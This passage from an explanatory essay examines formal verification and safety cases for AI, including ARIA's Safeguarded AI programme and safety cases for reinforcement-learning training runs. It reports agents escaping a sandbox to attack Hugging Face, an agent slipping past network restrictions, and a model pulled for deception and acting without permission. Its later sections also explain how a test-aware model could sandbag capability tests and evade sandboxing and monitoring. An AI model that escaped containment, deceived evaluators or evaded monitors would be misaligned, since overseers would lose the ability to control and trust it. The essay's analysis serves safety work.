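
This is correct, but the guarantee weakens with every step, just as the detector's small failure probability per image added up over an hour of driving. At ten steps per second, even ε = 10⁻⁶ gives a guarantee of only 96.5 per cent for one hour. Supporting that value by testing alone would take about 3 million independent steps without an error, so the same statistical problem arises for the world model.

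They also suggest verifying the system for short periods and switching to a backup when observations contradict the world model. This reduces risk only if the checks between periods detect an error before it causes harm. Shorter periods alone do not help, since sixty one-minute guarantees carry the same total risk as one guarantee of an hour.

Another reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. This inference seems too quick, because a dangerous system needs accurate predictions only about its own plan, whereas W must cover every relevant outcome of every output that the verifier approves.

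Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least stated explicitly. This is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions, but they can still be false, and "guaranteed" is a strong word for a conclusion that depends on them.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing a set of actions a person might take and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. For a self-driving car, the set could contain every pedestrian movement at up to 3 metres per second. A useful set is hard to find for a chatbot, because a reader might respond to any answer by hurting a neighbour. If the world model allowed for every response, the verifier could not approve any answer.

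### Harms that resist definition

A proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a definition of "harmful". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the word is vague and that whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the recipient. Proving only that the chatbot never gives advice it *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, which nobody has for the neural networks behind chatbots.

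A developer could use a measurable substitute, such as a rule that the chatbot never recommends more than the maximum dose on the leaflet. But a chatbot that tells a diabetic to stop taking insulin obeys this rule. Such gaps between a rule and its purpose matter more when a system is better at searching for ways to meet the rule.

If the specification relies on a second neural network trained on examples to classify outcomes as harmful or not, the safety argument needs a generalisation premise for that network's outputs on new cases, just as it does for the pedestrian detector's boxes. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data do not determine people's preferences uniquely.

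They reply that other approaches to AI safety also require specifying what the system should do, and that AI systems can help to suggest and criticise specifications. They point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its components. For example, avoiding collisions has a workable definition in terms of positions, even though correct recognition of a pedestrian does not. Some useful specifications are narrow, such as the requirement that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this for a fixed list of sequences would be valuable, but the proof would not cover a new sequence with the same effect.

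### Proofs about a model of the world

Andrew Dickson and others have objected that a proof concerns a model of the world rather than the world itself. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, since they cite formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In one well-known type of attack, a program reads the same row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. A proof that assumes memory is reliable does not cover such an attack.

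Their most ambitious answer is to extend the proof to the physical level, with world models verified against the laws of physics and hardware that reveals tampering. This would remove only some of the false premises. They note that a perfect theory of physics would still not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

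The objection therefore shows that the value of such proofs depends on how much evidence supports W, not that they are useless. That evidence is plentiful for a processor and scarce for a national economy.

### Safeguarded AI

The British research agency ARIA is funding work on these ideas through a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

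Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says the plan changed because AI progressed faster than expected and international agreement on a gatekeeper became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) argues that better tools will achieve more than specialised AI systems to use them.

According to ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. First-round projects can finish. Researchers on one of them, which covers pharmaceutical supply chains, have interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. Neither the thesis nor the web page reports a general-purpose AI model operating under the kind of guarantee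 proposed in 2024.

Most of the programme now consists of infrastructure. Researchers are designing languages that can describe software, physical motion, chance and neural networks together. They also plan a database that can require a proof before it stores a statement, so that many AI agents can build on each other's theorems without trusting each other. The funding for tools is fully allocated, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. A call for cybersecurity projects that closed on 1 July 2026 offered money to build verified components and to attack them.

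Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme, as an encouraging precedent. In that programme, formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort required for proof has grown steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can reduce it.

The new focus also avoids some of the objections, though ARIA did not give them as its reason for the change. A world model of a software component is far simpler than one of a supply chain, and "the program never writes outside its own memory" is far easier to define than "harm".

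### Proving the output instead of the model

A proof about a language model itself would need a formula that separates good answers from bad ones for every prompt in some defined set. Even with such a formula, the proof would be difficult because large language models are far bigger than the transformers that are already hard to check with network verifiers.

A proof about an output doesn't have to refer to the network that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the AI system. The system can search for a proof by any method, and a checker of a few hundred lines of code can then accept or reject the result. If the developer retrains the model, the proofs about its earlier outputs remain valid.

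One example is the translation of programs from C to Rust, where the old program serves as most of the specification. A C function might add two signed 32-bit integers and halve the sum. If both numbers are 2 billion, the sum is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, and the C standard does not define what happens. It is then unclear what it means for the new program to do the same as the old one. Adding the premise that both inputs are between 0 and 1 billion ensures that the sum fits, so the two programs can be proved equivalent. Any code that calls the function must then keep its inputs within that range. If the old program contains a mistake, such as halving a sum that should have been divided by three, the new program will contain it too, and the proof of equivalence will still be valid.

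Control systems allow something similar. Suppose a language model suggests speeds for a warehouse robot whose brakes take off 2 metres per second every second. From a speed of v, the robot needs v²/4 metres to stop. Every tenth of a second, a small program considers the suggested speed and accepts it only if

d − 0.1v ≥ v²/4

where d is the distance to the wall. Otherwise it brakes. At 2.5 metres from the wall, the program refuses a speed of 3 metres per second, because the robot would have 2.2 metres left and need 2.25. It accepts 2.9. If the robot starts with enough room to stop, each accepted step leaves enough room again, so by induction it never hits the wall, whatever the language model suggests.

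This proof is a few lines long and would hold even if the model were malicious. It assumes that d is correct, that the brakes work as stated and that the robot changes speed instantly when the program accepts a suggestion. Engineers can measure the first two and add a margin for the third.

As proofs become easier to produce, the remaining trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", as Ammann puts it. Part of the programme therefore studies how people can audit those, for example with tools that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions. For many uses of a general-purpose model, however, there is no specification to audit yet. The verifier can check a translated program or a robot's speed, but not the answer to a parent's question about a fever.

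### Inability arguments and capability tests

Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, have turned to safety cases of a different kind. Many contain an *inability argument*, which claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. If the model could carry out a new type of cyberattack, it would solve at least one of these test tasks.
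2. It solved none of them.
3. Therefore it cannot carry out a new type of cyberattack.

The step to the conclusion is deductive, so a theorem prover would accept it at once. Line 2 is a test result. Almost all the doubt is about line 1, which is false if the tasks are harder than a real attack, if the testers gave the model poor tools, or if the model recognised the test and failed on purpose.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The template lacks an argument connecting the evidence to the claim, which line 1 above provides. The notation is a minor problem, since GSN allows evidence to support a goal directly. The bigger problem is inferring "no risk" from some failed tests.

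More broadly, Feakins and colleagues complain that frontier safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they didn't crash when tested. Advocates of frontier safety cases cite the method's record in nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this record doesn't support safety cases that leave out the methods behind it. Their point is fair, but aircraft engineers can calculate from a drawing how far a wing will bend, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Evidence from development would strengthen a frontier safety case, though probably by less than it strengthens one for an aircraft.

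*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the arguments in use into five overlapping types: demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based and normative. Comparative arguments are useful where nobody knows the right answer. For instance, if experts disagree about which bid for a government contract is best, a team can still compare an AI system that assesses bids with the existing procedure. Showing that the system is no worse than the existing procedure establishes that it is acceptable only if that procedure was acceptable, and Lee and colleagues note that such procedures often never had formal approval.

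Formal methods are one of seven families of evidence in the survey, alongside experiments, expert judgement and operational data. Lee and colleagues see the reasoning in AI safety cases moving from deduction towards induction and statistics.

The word "formal" can also mislead. Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes "formal safety assertions" that software can combine automatically. Its example assertion records that an image classifier scored 0.85 under a particular attack, which is a test result and not a proof. One proposed rule gives a pair of models that vote together the lower of their two scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. The paper calls this conservative, but an attempt to prove the rule would have shown that 0.6 can be too high. The models may resist attack on different images, so both may resist on as few as 40 per cent of them. If a tied vote counts as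 a failure, the pair's true score can therefore be as low as 0.4.

### A safety case for a training run

A model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation.

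According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, contain it in a sandbox, and monitor what it does. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to conceal its plans. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run.

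This answers part of the criticism by Feakins and colleagues, because the argument now begins during training. However, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's earlier training or later use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from research to public release, and lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced.

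The following table reconstructs an argument from these safeguards. It is not OpenAI's own safety case.

| Step | Reasoning | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Harm outside the sandbox requires a harmful action, a way out and a failure to stop the model in time. | Deductive | Exact definitions |
| The model rarely attempts harmful actions. | Inductive | Tests of its behaviour |
| The sandbox holds. | Inductive | Escape attempts by OpenAI's strongest models |
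| Monitoring detects harmful actions in time. | Inductive | Measured detection rates |
| A serious alert that nobody acknowledges pauses the run. | Deductive, if someone proves it | Tests, or a proof about the program |

If each of the three safeguards fails once in 100 dangerous situations, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. If the failures are not independent, the safeguards could all fail together as often as once in 100. A model that recognises tests could undermine all three by behaving well in the evaluations, making half-hearted attempts to escape and avoiding the actions that monitors look for. OpenAI's advice to track whether models notice that they are being tested therefore matters for the whole argument, not just the second row.

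Neither news report mentions a formal proof among the safeguards. The tests can still refute the claim that a model behaves well, though a good result only supports it. For example, thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to go ahead without permission.

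The sandbox is the best candidate for proof in such a safety case. It is ordinary software with a requirement that engineers can write down, and seL4 shows that isolation proofs can hold up against determined attacks. The specification would have to cover every route out of the sandbox. In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A proof would have prevented this only if its model of the network had included that route.
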